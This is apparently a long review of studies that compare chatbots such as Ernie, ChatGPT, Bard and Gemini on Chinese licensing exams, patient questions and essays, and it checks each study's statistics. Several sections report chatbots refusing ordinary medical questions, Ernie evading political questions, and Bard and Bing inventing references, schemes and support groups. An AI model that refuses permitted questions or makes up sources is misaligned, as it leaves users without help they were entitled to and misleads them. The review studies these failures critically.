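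Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots on Ultrasound Examinations*, used 554 questions from a medical college in Sichuan, of which 422 had a fixed answer. Ernie 3.5 got 258 of these right (61%) when asked in Chinese, and GPT-3.5 got 229 (54%). Much of the difference came from 48 questions with more than one correct option, where Ernie got 19 right and GPT-3.5 got 5. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Ernie "outperforms ChatGPT", but they tested an OpenAI model that was already out of date when they finished the experiment in October 2024, five months after the release of GPT-4o.

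### A ranking that its own numbers reverse

The largest licensing study shows why an abstract is worth checking against the tables. In *Multiple Large Language Models' Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 4,200 questions from the 2018 to 2024 exams. According to the abstract, GPT-4 had the highest overall accuracy (77.0%), followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek (75.8%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

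The abstract also lists each model's accuracy on the four units of the exam. Every unit has 150 questions, so the overall accuracy should be the plain average of the four:

GPT-4: (66.57 + 69.05 + 71.71 + 80.67) / 4 = 72.0%

DeepSeek: (73.2 + 70.3 + 71.5 + 78.2) / 4 = 73.3%

DeepSeek is now ahead. The paper lists GPT-4's marks in the seven exams year by year, and they add up to 3,024 out of 4,200, again 72.0%. Diao and colleagues report 72.6% for GPT-4 in the body of the paper, and nothing in their tables leads to 77.0%.

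The Chinese models' figures have a different problem, which is that their average marks don't match their unit scores. DeepSeek's average mark of 454.8 out of 600 does correspond to 75.8%, but its unit scores give 73.3%. Ernie Bot's average mark corresponds to 73.7% and its unit scores to 69.2%, so it ranks above GPT-4 by one measure and below it by the other. Ernie's results for 2020 can't all be right either, because Diao and colleagues report 473 marks, or 78.8%, but also that no Chinese model scored above 75.1% on any single unit.

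DeepSeek therefore leads GPT-4 by 1.3 points on the unit scores or by 3.8 points on the average marks. Chance could explain the smaller lead, but not easily the larger one. Neither measure supports ranking GPT-4 first.

Diao and colleagues don't name the version of Ernie they tested. Baidu released Ernie 4.0 and Ernie 4.5 in the two years before they submitted the paper in May 2025, so readers can't tell which model produced the score. The researchers asked each question only once. They turned down the randomness in OpenAI's models but left the Chinese models on their default settings, and they replaced all images with descriptions written by doctors.

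Their comparison with people is also uncertain. They put the average candidate at between 70% and 76%, depending on the year, but an official score report for one sitting gives an average of 58%, below the pass mark. A chatbot that scores 72% is average by their figures but excellent by the official one.

| Test in Chinese | Questions | Baidu | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam, one full set | 600 | Ernie Bot 4.0 83.8% | GPT-4o 83.8%, GPT-4 72.3% |
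| Medical licensing exam of 2023 (Yao and colleagues) | 600 | Ernie 3.5 80.8% | GPT-4o 83.8% |
| Medical licensing exams, 2018 to 2024 (Diao and colleagues) | 4,200 | Ernie, version not named, 69.2% or 73.7% | GPT-4 72.0% |
| School subjects (Hou and colleagues) | 4,351 | Ernie Bot 4.0 85.5% | GPT-4 70.6%, ChatGPT 54.6% |
| Ultrasound exams (Zhang and colleagues) | 422 | Ernie 3.5 61.1% | GPT-3.5 54.3% |

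### Language, training data and local content

Where Ernie beat an OpenAI model, it may have processed the Chinese text better, been trained on more material about the subject, or had more information about matters specific to China. The studies make it possible to roughly separate these explanations.

Language is the easiest to test, because researchers can translate the questions and ask them again. If GPT-4o had trouble reading Chinese, its score should have risen in English. It fell from 83.8% to 81.0% when Yao and colleagues translated the licensing exam and had a bilingual scholar check the result. GPT-3.5 also did slightly worse in English on the ultrasound questions, answering 219 correctly, compared with 229 in Chinese. Translation errors probably account for some of the loss and could hide a small language barrier, but a large one seems unlikely for these models. Yao and colleagues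 suspect, however, that poor Chinese was part of Llama 3's trouble, since it did worse on simple questions than on complex ones.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Ernie's correct answers fell from 258 to 244 in English, a loss of 14, while GPT-3.5 lost 10. The abstract nevertheless concludes that Ernie's performance declined less than ChatGPT's. The difference is too small to matter, but the study gives no reason to think that Ernie is less affected by a change of language.

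Results are mixed on whether Ernie has an advantage on local content, meaning facts that hold only in China, such as its health regulations. On the licensing set where Ernie 4.0 and GPT-4o tied, Ernie correctly answered 11 of the 13 questions on regulations, compared with 8 for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-4. But on the 28 policy and ethics questions in Yao and colleagues' exam, GPT-4o did best of the seven models, with 24 correct, and Ernie did worse than on the rest of the exam. With so few questions, neither result is firm.

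Local content also makes up too little of the exam to explain the whole gap between Ernie 4.0 and GPT-4. Ernie answered 69 more questions correctly, and only 7 of the 69 came from regulations and medical ethics. The rest came from ordinary medicine, such as paediatrics, where Ernie got 18 of 21 and GPT-4 got 12. (Some of those questions may depend on Chinese treatment guidelines, so 7 is a minimum.)

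The effect should be larger in traditional Chinese medicine, where nearly all the content is local. In *Supporting postgraduate exam preparation with large language models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on the 2023 entrance exam for master's students in that field, which has 165 questions and a pass mark of 117 points. Ernie Bot scored 146 points and ChatGLM, another Chinese model, scored 136.5, while GPT-4 just failed with 112. But iFlytek's SparkDesk, which is also Chinese, scored 86, so Chinese models do not always do well on this exam.

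Even Ernie answered only 83 of the 165 questions correctly. One question asked how a classical medical text describes men at "five times eight", meaning the age of 40, and Ernie wrongly answered that their tendons and bones are strong. On a question about the causes of a mild fever, GPT-4 explained that one of the options could cause it but didn't choose that option. Wang and colleagues asked each question once. Like Diao and colleagues, they don't name the version of Ernie they tested, so a paper from January 2026 isn't evidence of how Ernie performed that month.

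That leaves training data, which Yao and colleagues consider the most likely cause of the differences. Hou and colleagues' results fit this view. Yi-6B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 68.8% on their school questions, far above ChatGPT and close to GPT-4. A model that small could hardly have beaten ChatGPT by reasoning better, so it had probably learned more of the relevant material. Training data could also explain why GPT-4o got 69 more questions right than GPT-4 on the Chinese licensing set, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on medical exams in English.

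This is an argument by elimination, since the companies don't publish their training data. It also doesn't show what kind of material helped. Hou and colleagues avoided national exams and used local homework and mock tests, which they thought were less likely to be in the training data. But they took this material from two Chinese websites, and a company that collects mainly Chinese text is more likely to have picked up those pages than one that collects mainly English. So some of the Chinese models' lead may come from having been trained on the test questions.

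### Written answers to patients

Ernie has done less well when doctors judged its written answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, took 239 questions that autistic patients had put to doctors on DXY, a Chinese medical website, and left in the spelling mistakes and dialect words. In August 2023 they put the same questions to GPT-4 and Ernie Bot 2.2.3. They removed phrases that would identify a chatbot, and three senior physicians then rated all the answers without knowing who had written them.

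He and colleagues had expected Ernie to do better than ChatGPT because Baidu had trained it on more Chinese text. But the raters preferred the original doctor's answer in 47% of cases, GPT-4's in 35% and Ernie's in 18%. The raters found 60% of the doctors' answers useful, compared with 50% of GPT-4's and 30% of Ernie's. GPT-4 beat the doctors only on empathy, averaging 3.64 out of 5 against 3.13 for the doctors and 3.11 for Ernie.

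The study reports errors in 27% of ratings for doctors, 29% for GPT-4 and 43% for Ernie. It counted any rating below 4 on a five-point correctness scale as an error, so errors include answers that a rater considered "partially correct". The percentages are shares of ratings, with three ratings per answer, so one strict rater could raise all of them. The 43% figure doesn't mean that 43% of Ernie's answers contained a false statement. Average correctness scores were much closer together, at 3.66 for doctors, 3.73 for GPT-4 and 3.52 for Ernie.

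Version 2.1.0 of Ernie Bot, from June 2023, already used Ernie 3.5, so version 2.2.3 probably did too. If so, the model that Baidu had just declared better than GPT-4 at several Chinese-language skills scored below GPT-4 on all four qualities that the physicians rated. Answering patients' questions in Chinese evidently takes different skills from choosing the right option in an exam.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*, found the same order with 27 medical conversations and 7 case reports. In the conversations, ChatGPT scored 13.41 out of 16 and Ernie Bot 12.56. Doctor PuJiang, a medical chatbot from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, scored highest with 13.95. Five doctors rated the answers blind, but the researchers had also drawn up the criteria, which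 gave up to five points for manner, such as tone and politeness. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than Doctor PuJiang on medical content alone.

The ultrasound study is the exception. Five specialists rated Ernie's short answers in Chinese at 3.36 out of 5 on average and GPT-3.5's at 2.93. Zhang and colleagues also report a clear lead for Ernie in defining technical terms, 3.37 against 2.86. But another table in their paper shows how many definitions received each score, and the averages calculated from those counts are 3.11 for Ernie and 3.05 for GPT-3.5. Until they explain the discrepancy, only the result for short answers can be treated as evidence that Ernie did better.

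### Political questions

Ernie avoids some political topics, which medical exams rarely cover. Feng tried both chatbots in 2023 for *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*. When she asked whether China is a democratic nation, Ernie replied that it "hasn't learned how to answer this question yet". It gave short introductions to Chinese politicians, but if a prompt contained a name such as Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, it told the user to start a new conversation on a different topic. ChatGPT answered these questions and follow-ups. Ernie was better on recent events because ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021.

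Chinese developers have reason to be careful. Rudolph and his co-authors report that China banned a chatbot called ChatYuan in February 2023 after it described the war in Ukraine as a war of aggression.

Feng's test shows that Ernie avoided some subjects, but not how often. She also wrote to ChatGPT in English and to Ernie in Chinese, so the language of the questions could have contributed to the difference. To measure a refusal rate, researchers would need to ask both chatbots a fixed list of political questions, in both languages and several times each. They would also need to count evasive answers, separately from refusals, because a reply that changes the subject is just as unhelpful to a student of Chinese politics.

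The school results show that Ernie 4.0 does not avoid all political questions. Hou and colleagues' 13 arts subjects include politics at both middle and high school. If Ernie had refused every question in those two subjects, its arts average could not have exceeded 11/13, or 84.6%. It was 90.8%, so Ernie must have answered many of them. However, school questions have officially approved answers, and a question about whether China is a democracy may be harder for Ernie without a list of options.

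Xu and colleagues gave any answer free of politically sensitive expressions one point towards its medical quality score. All three chatbots earned the full point, so the rule did not affect their ranking. In a test on history or law, the same rule would reward a chatbot for leaving out politically sensitive material.

### Baidu's newer models

Baidu has continued to claim that its models outperform OpenAI's. Fortune reported that in March 2025 Baidu cited several industry benchmarks to claim that Ernie 4.5 was better than GPT-4.5 at generating text. Baidu also claimed that Ernie 5.0 had better results in Chinese than the leading English-language models, but VentureBeat noted that Baidu had not published full benchmark details or raw scores.

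Ernie 5.0 has an outside result from LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In January 2026 it ranked eighth in the world for text, with 1,460 points, and first among Chinese models, according to The Decoder. It came second in mathematics, behind GPT-5.2. Users choose their own questions, so Baidu could not pick favourable ones, but their votes measure preference rather than accuracy. The models are also closer than their ranks suggest, since a model with a 50-point lead over another wins only about 57% of the votes between them.

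Access to Baidu's models is much easier than it was in 2023. According to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026), Li used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", but in November 2026 Baidu released the basic version of Ernie 5.5 Flash for anyone to download. The chatbot-ready Flash Preview followed, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Researchers abroad with enough computing power can now test Baidu's newest model without an account, though the download lacks the search engine and filters of the Ernie Bot website. LMArena's January result for Ernie 5.0 is a poor substitute for such a test, because that model has around 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and Ernie 5.5 Flash has 280 billion, so the newer model could be better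 or worse.

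## Experts' ratings of written answers to professional questions

Patients and professionals usually ask chatbots open questions rather than multiple-choice ones, and get several paragraphs back. There is no official answer key for these responses, so researchers who compare them usually ask specialists to grade them. The method is popular in medicine, partly because a dozen questions, two chatbots and a few willing colleagues are enough for a paper.

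Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu (2024) followed the usual steps in *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion*. They wrote 14 questions about ending a pregnancy with pills, based on the frequently asked questions on two American organisations' websites. On 7 October 2023, one of them pasted each question into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Bard. The other two, both from gynaecology departments, independently scored every answer on two Likert scales: accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (correct), and completeness from 1 (significant parts missing) to 3 (comprehensive). They checked the answers against the two websites and, where something didn't match, against American gynaecologists' guidelines. If their scores differed, all three researchers discussed the answer until they agreed.

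The points on a Likert scale may not be equally spaced, so many researchers prefer the median, or middle score, to the mean. ChatGPT and Bard both had a median accuracy of 5, "nearly all correct". ChatGPT scored higher on eight questions, Bard scored higher on four and they tied on two, a split that chance could easily produce.

An answer can score 5 and still contain an important mistake. Both chatbots got a 5 for their answers to "How do I know the pills worked?", although they suggested taking a home pregnancy test within a few days to a week. The recommended wait is at least four weeks, because the hormone that the test detects takes that long to subside. A patient who tested early could wrongly conclude that the abortion had failed.

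### Refusals

Bard at first declined five of the 14 questions. When Mediboina and colleagues repeated one of them word for word, Bard gave an answer that scored the maximum of 6, so lack of knowledge wasn't the reason. Rewording produced two more answers, but two questions remained unanswered after three rewordings. The researchers scored these 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so a refusal counted as worse than a completely wrong answer.

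Bard's mean accuracy was therefore 4.5, against 5.3 for ChatGPT. Without the two refusals, the means on the remaining 12 questions were 5.25 for Bard and 5.33 for ChatGPT. If the researchers had accepted only first replies and scored all five refusals 0, Bard's mean would have dropped to 3.4. Its median is 5 in all three cases. Reporting only medians can thus hide a chatbot's failure to answer more than a third of the questions.

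Refusals had a larger effect in one of the first well-known comparisons, *How AI responds to common lung cancer questions* (2023). Rahsepar, Tavakoli, Kim and colleagues put 40 questions about lung cancer and screening to ChatGPT, Bard and the search engines Bing and Google. Three researchers each asked all 40, giving 120 responses per tool, and two radiologists reviewed every response. Bard answered 62 correctly, 11 partly correctly and 24 incorrectly, and left 23 unanswered.

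| Tool | Correct answers | Accuracy, refusals counted as wrong | Accuracy, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 85 | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Bing | 74 | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Google search | 66 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Bard | 62 | 51.7% | 63.9% |

Bard ranks last under the first rule for scoring refusals and second under the other. ChatGPT ranks first under both. No other way of scoring the refusals could have put Bard ahead, because even if it had answered all 23 remaining questions correctly, it would only have tied with ChatGPT at 85.

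The abstract treats Bard's refusals in two ways without saying so. Its percentages count them as wrong answers, but its odds ratio of 1.55 leaves them out (99 correct or partly correct answers to 21 wrong for ChatGPT, 73 to 24 for Bard). Counting them as wrong nearly doubles the ratio, to 3.0. The abstract also presents the 1.55 as meaning that ChatGPT was about 1.5 times as likely as Bard to give a correct or partly correct answer, but an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. Without the refusals, the shares are 83% and 75%, so ChatGPT was only 1.1 times as likely to be at least partly right. A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.19. The abstract reports 0.004, perhaps from a more elaborate model.

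The best way to score refusals depends on the user. Counting them as wrong measures how often the chatbot helps, while leaving them out measures how far to trust the answers it does give. Leaving them out also raises the score of a chatbot that declines mainly hard questions. A user who mainly fears being misled might compare the number of wrong answers instead. Bard gave 24 and Bing gave 33, so Bard was safer for that user, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

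Bard sometimes answered questions it should have declined. Rahsepar and colleagues asked about categories 5 and 6 of Lung-RADS, a system for classifying lung scans that has no such categories. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 and Bard chatbots in responding to common patient questions* (Belge Bilgin, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bard gave survival rates for them.

### Counting ratings instead of answers

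Belge Bilgin and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Bard twelve questions about Pluvicto, a drug that delivers radiation to prostate cancer cells. Four oncologists and four nuclear radiologists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged GPT-4's answers incorrect or only partially correct 17% of the time, and Bard's 29%.

As in the study of answers to autistic patients, these are shares of ratings, not of answers. Eight specialists each rated 12 answers from each chatbot, for a total of 96 ratings per chatbot. GPT-4 received 16 low ratings and Bard received 28. GPT-4's 16 could have come from two answers that all eight specialists rated low, or from all 12 answers, each rated low by one or two specialists.

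The difference also affects the statistics. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a test that treats the 96 ratings as independent, but eight specialists rated each answer, and their ratings of the same answer are not separate evidence about the chatbot. If the specialists had agreed perfectly, the comparison would have been between two poor answers out of 12 and three or four out of 12, which is no evidence of a difference. The actual strength of the evidence lies between these two extremes. Both chatbots had a median accuracy of 3 out of 4, and the specialists found Bard's answers easier to read.

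### Raters who disagree

Neo, Ser and Tay (2024), in *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns*, collected 246 usable questions from stroke patients and caregivers at a Singapore hospital and condensed them into ten. In February 2024 they asked ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) and Bard the ten questions and used the first answer to each. Three doctors, with half a year, four years and 20 years of specialist experience, graded the answers' accuracy, safety, relevance and readability as satisfactory, borderline or unsatisfactory.

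Bard received 91 satisfactory grades out of 120, and ChatGPT received 79. Their accuracy grades were identical, but Bard did better on relevance (24 satisfactory grades against 16) and safety (19 against 14). For example, ChatGPT suggested that good hydration could reduce a swollen limb, which may be bad advice for a patient with heart failure. Neither chatbot recognised that a patient who asks about low mood might be thinking of self-harm.

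Both chatbots made up sources of help. ChatGPT recommended a support group called the National Stroke Association of Singapore, which does not exist. Bard described a fictitious financial scheme, "Edusave for Medical Needs", and gave a link for a dietitians' association that led to the Dyslexia Association of Singapore. The doctors still graded each chatbot's accuracy as satisfactory 73% of the time. A caregiver who tried to apply for the scheme might have graded accuracy lower.

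The three doctors often disagreed with one another. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In this formula *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two doctors each read 100 answers and mark 10 as unsafe, but only five answers are marked by both. They agree on 90 answers, five unsafe and 85 safe. If each had picked 10 at random, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to three or more raters by averaging over all pairs.

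Neo and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.181. Assuming they pooled all the grades, any two of the doctors agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 55% expected by chance. Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because if nearly every answer is good, chance agreement is already high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. But with this much disagreement, Bard's lead of 12 grades on ten questions is weak evidence that it was better, and the researchers did not test the lead for significance.

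Clearer criteria probably make ratings more reliable. In *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, three blinded investigators scored chatbots' texts about appendicitis on 16 criteria, and their reliability ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. On a scale from 16 to 80, Bard and GPT-4 scored about the same, with 62.3 and 62.0 points, and Claude 2 scored lower, with 51.3.

Some researchers avoid disagreement between raters by having them agree on a single score. Mediboina and colleagues did this, but they don't report how often the first scores had differed. In *Application and accuracy of artificial intelligence-derived large language models*, Ferro Desideri, Roth and colleagues (2023) had three retina specialists settle each score together. On questions about eye injections, ChatGPT did best, followed by Bard and Bing. The paper also reports a low reliability figure, 0.237, for how closely the chatbots' scores matched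 one another. This means that the chatbots tended to do well on different questions, not that the specialists disagreed.

### Knowing the source and rewarding length

*Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots' Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025) used raters who knew the source of each text. The raters were information scientists, who summarise medical research for doctors. Working in pairs, they judged how well each chatbot's answer matched a summary that one of the pair had written. To limit subjectivity, the team first had the chatbots reduce every text to a list of key points. None of these teams showed raters the same answers with the names swapped, which could have measured how much knowing the source affects ratings.

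Some rating scales can favour chatbots that write longer answers. Mediboina and colleagues reserved the top completeness score for answers that went beyond what the question required. Belge Bilgin and colleagues' specialists gave the top accuracy score only to answers that were "completely correct and comprehensive", so a brief answer could lose a point for accuracy without containing a mistake. But longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. ChatGPT's more complete answers about abortion tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.47, although this may be chance because there were only 14 answers.

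In the information scientists' study, by contrast, any additional point in either text reduced a "total alignment" between the chatbot's answer and the human summary to a "partial" one. Only 47 of 225 chatbot answers were in total alignment. In 151 of the 177 partial cases, the two texts agreed on everything they both covered, but one or both made additional points. Only 27 answers (12%) conflicted with the human summary.

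None of these studies isolated the effect of answer length on the rankings, so its size is unclear. Length probably mattered little in the Singapore study, where Bard's answers averaged 352 words and ChatGPT's 328. Researchers could test the effect by asking every chatbot for 200 words and seeing whether the order changed.

### Experts as the only standard

In many rating studies, the raters' opinion is the only reference standard. Neo and colleagues treated each specialist's judgement as "the ground truth", but their specialists disagreed so often that the study in effect had three different reference standards. The prostate cancer study likewise relied on the opinions of its eight specialists.

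A written guideline is a better standard, since readers can look up the passage and check the score, but guidelines differ between countries and chatbots may have access to the text. Mediboina and colleagues took both their questions and their first standard from public websites, which GPT-3.5 may have had in its training data and Bard could search. Blasingame and colleagues refused to call their summaries a reference standard because no doctor had checked them, so their study measures similarity to a librarian's work and not accuracy.

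### Newer chatbots and unsafe answers

The lung cancer researchers repeated their test about two years later with five newer chatbots. Radiology Business' *Are LLMs ready for radiology?* reports scores of just over 75% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 74% for Google's Gemini, so the earlier gap of 19 points between the two companies had almost closed. Gemini scored 22 points higher than Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, if Bard's refusals are counted as wrong answers, but only ten points higher if they are excluded. Much of Google's improvement may therefore have come from answering more questions.

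More recently, researchers have also asked whether answers could do harm. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per field classified the answers, rating 19.6% highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

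The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and acknowledged that this may have exaggerated the problem, so an ordinary user should not expect an error rate of a fifth. One question, quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, was about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that there are some. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

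The answers also date from February 2025, 14 months before the paper appeared. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, all long out of date by the end of 2026.

The audit gives little basis for ranking the five chatbots. Their overall quality did not differ significantly (p = 0.566). Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected (p = 0.038), but this is weak evidence because any of the five could have stood out by chance. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that would leave only 20 such answers for the other four combined. The statistic in the abstract implies about 15 for Grok.

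The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. In 2023, Bard declined 23 of 120 questions about lung cancer, and researchers counted that against it. The best response to a question with a false premise is to correct the premise, but refusing to answer would do less harm than recommending how much raw milk to drink.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, used more ordinary questions and current models. In May 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qianwen 3.6-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao) 44 questions that parents might have about vitamin D deficiency. Five health professionals studied reference answers based on guidelines, then marked each chatbot answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided.

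The raters judged 20 of the 220 answers (9.1%) unsafe. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.842, which at that rate of unsafe answers means any two raters agreed about 97% of the time. They didn't see the names and read the answers in random order, but they saw each answer at full length and in its original format, as a parent would, so Shi and colleagues don't call the study fully blinded.

ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers and Doubao six. Even if Doubao's six included both of the questions ChatGPT failed, leaving four that only Doubao failed, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125). A study would need roughly 150 questions to distinguish two such rates reliably. Doubao also had the highest score for overall quality, so a general impression of quality is a poor guide to safety. Its answers were also the hardest to read, at a level suited to American college students.

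The study used the word "unsafe" broadly. Recurring faults included recommending blood tests too widely and encouraging parents to diagnose rickets from the shape of a child's bones. Before each question, the researchers told the chatbot to state clearly when a child needed medical care. Most parents wouldn't think to add that, so they might get more unsafe answers than the researchers did.

Other recent studies give quite different rates of harmful answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues found between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) of answers to patients' questions unsafe. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* (2026) found no harmful advice in 100 answers from five chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini. These rates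 depend heavily on the questions and the definition of harm, so only comparisons within a study are very informative.

In studies that rate both chatbots, ChatGPT now tends to beat Gemini. Its median accuracy score on vitamin D was 5 out of 5, against Gemini's 4. On bladder cancer it averaged 2.63 out of 3 for agreement with guidelines, and Gemini came last with 1.49. Two other 2026 studies, *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* on breast cancer and *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions* on the acne drug isotretinoin, also favoured ChatGPT for accuracy, although Gemini's answers about isotretinoin were easier to read. Yet the two chatbots had tied at 94% on the neurology exam questions that spring. The bladder cancer study suggests one reason for the difference. Gemini's answers there did not contradict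 the guidelines but left out key information, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test for omissions because the candidate only has to pick an option.

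## Marking chatbots as if they were students

Lecturers take off marks for omissions, wrong facts, weak arguments and missing references. Rudolph and his two co-authors did the same in their spring 2023 test, when they marked Bing Chat, Bard and the two versions of ChatGPT as if they were students on the same course. Most of the 15 questions came from ten subjects, including sociology, business, history and German literature, and others involved Chinese texts or searches for academic literature.

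They used an American grading scale, on which an A starts at 90%, a B at 80%, a C at 70% and a D at 60%, and anything lower is an F. They divided the marking according to their expertise, compared the answers for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity, and then discussed the grades. They did not write a marking scheme for individual questions. They admit they were not always experts in the subject, and they don't mention hiding which chatbot had written which answer.

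GPT-4 scored highest, with GPT-3.5 close behind, but both averaged below a B. Bing Chat and Bard averaged an F. On individual questions, GPT-4 earned four As, GPT-3.5 and Bing Chat earned one each, and Bard earned none.

The single As were for a puzzle that asks for eight 8s adding up to 1,000. The answer is 888 + 88 + 8 + 8 + 8. Bard replied that this was impossible because eight 8s make 64. The puzzle is old, so the other chatbots may have remembered the solution. When asked about the most-cited articles on ChatGPT in higher education, Bard made up its references, including one by "John Smith and Jane Doe".

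### What the F grades measured

Some of Bard's mistakes were clearly the model's own, because they concerned books so famous that no chatbot should need a search engine for them. In its essay on *The Grapes of Wrath*, Bard wrote that the hero's father dies, although he survives the novel. It also wrote that Goethe's Faust goes to hell, although he is saved.

Other marks depended more on the product. Bard couldn't answer two questions because it lacked Chinese, and it declined a third on the grounds that it was only a language model. If those three answers scored nothing, Bard would have needed an average of 75% on the other 12 to get even a D, so it could have done C-grade work on every question it attempted and still received an F.

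Bing Chat got an F, although it used the same model as the winner. The markers' main complaint was that its answers were too short. Search helped it with one question, about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, where it cited recent news. Neither version of ChatGPT could answer that question, because their training data ended before the telescope's launch. But when asked for articles on ChatGPT in higher education, Bing Chat said it couldn't find any, although a simple Google Scholar search turned up many.

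Marking a chatbot like a student also gives it no credit for admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked about a Chinese memoir, GPT-4 said it didn't know the book, while GPT-3.5 wrote a summary they considered passable. GPT-3.5 deserved the better mark, but a user would often prefer an admission of ignorance to a guess.

### Essays and short answers with set criteria

Williams (2024), in *Comparison of generative AI performance on undergraduate and postgraduate written assessments*, used a stricter design. In August and September 2023, he gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Bard and Bing Chat four biomedical essay questions, one from each of the three undergraduate years at University College London and one from a master's course. Four markers independently graded the 12 anonymised essays on five criteria, including scientific accuracy and coherence, using model answers as a guide.

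ChatGPT scored between 70% and 72% on all four essays, Bard between 62% and 67%, and Bing Chat between 53% and 64%. Twelve essays is a small sample, but the three chatbots ranked in the same order every time. If they had been equally good, there would have been a 1 in 216 chance of that happening. The same four people marked everything, so their preferences in style could have contributed to the consistent ranking.

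In Britain, 70% is the threshold for a first-class mark, so GPT-3.5 did roughly first-class work in London, while its average from Rudolph's team was a C at best. The questions and the marking scales both differed, and readers need to know the marker's country to interpret a score of 70%. Williams included no student essays, so his marks don't show where ChatGPT would have ranked in a class.

Even careful marking misses faults. In the essay on how the kidney controls its filtration rate, Bard got the effect of the vessels leading into the filter backwards, writing that narrowing them raises the rate and widening them lowers it. The only published comment on this passage is that it was repetitive and lacked detail, and Bard got 68% for scientific accuracy. For the master's essay, Williams also asked each chatbot for four references. Bing Chat formatted its references neatly but made them all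 up. References were not among the marking criteria, and this essay got Bing Chat's highest mark.

Bing Chat did far better in a South African study. In *My AI students*, Govender (2024) gave three chatbots 42 questions from final-year school exams in information technology and marked their answers against the official guide. Bing Chat got 68 of 74 marks (92%), ChatGPT 60 (81%) and Bard 50 (68%). The three averaged 80%.

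The length of the answers probably explains part of this reversal. In the London study, Williams asked for 1,000 words, but Bing Chat averaged 617 and ChatGPT 837. In the South African exams, 38 of the 42 questions were worth only one or two marks, so a brief answer could earn full marks. But Bard's London essays were as short as Bing Chat's and scored higher, so length can't be the whole explanation. Bing Chat could also search the web, and South Africa publishes its past papers with their marking guides, so it might have found the official answers.

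Which chatbot does better can also depend on the measure. In *Evaluating the Use of ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard as Self-Assessment Tools*, Khake, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) asked the two chatbots 261 short-answer questions from Indian ophthalmology exams and question banks. Three ophthalmologists scored each answer from 1 to 3. ChatGPT got 696 of 783 points (89%) and Bard got 685 (87%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

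Those percentages overstate performance because a completely wrong answer still earned one point out of three. On a scale that starts at zero, the scores would be 83% and 81%. The ophthalmologists also counted the "good" answers, which had to be accurate and contain more than 90% of the key information. ChatGPT gave 52 of these and Bard 18, a difference too large to be explained by chance. So the two chatbots were about equally likely to give an acceptable answer, but ChatGPT was more likely to give a thorough one. ChatGPT also gave 50 "poor" answers, which were wrong or left out more than half of the essential content, and Bard gave 44.

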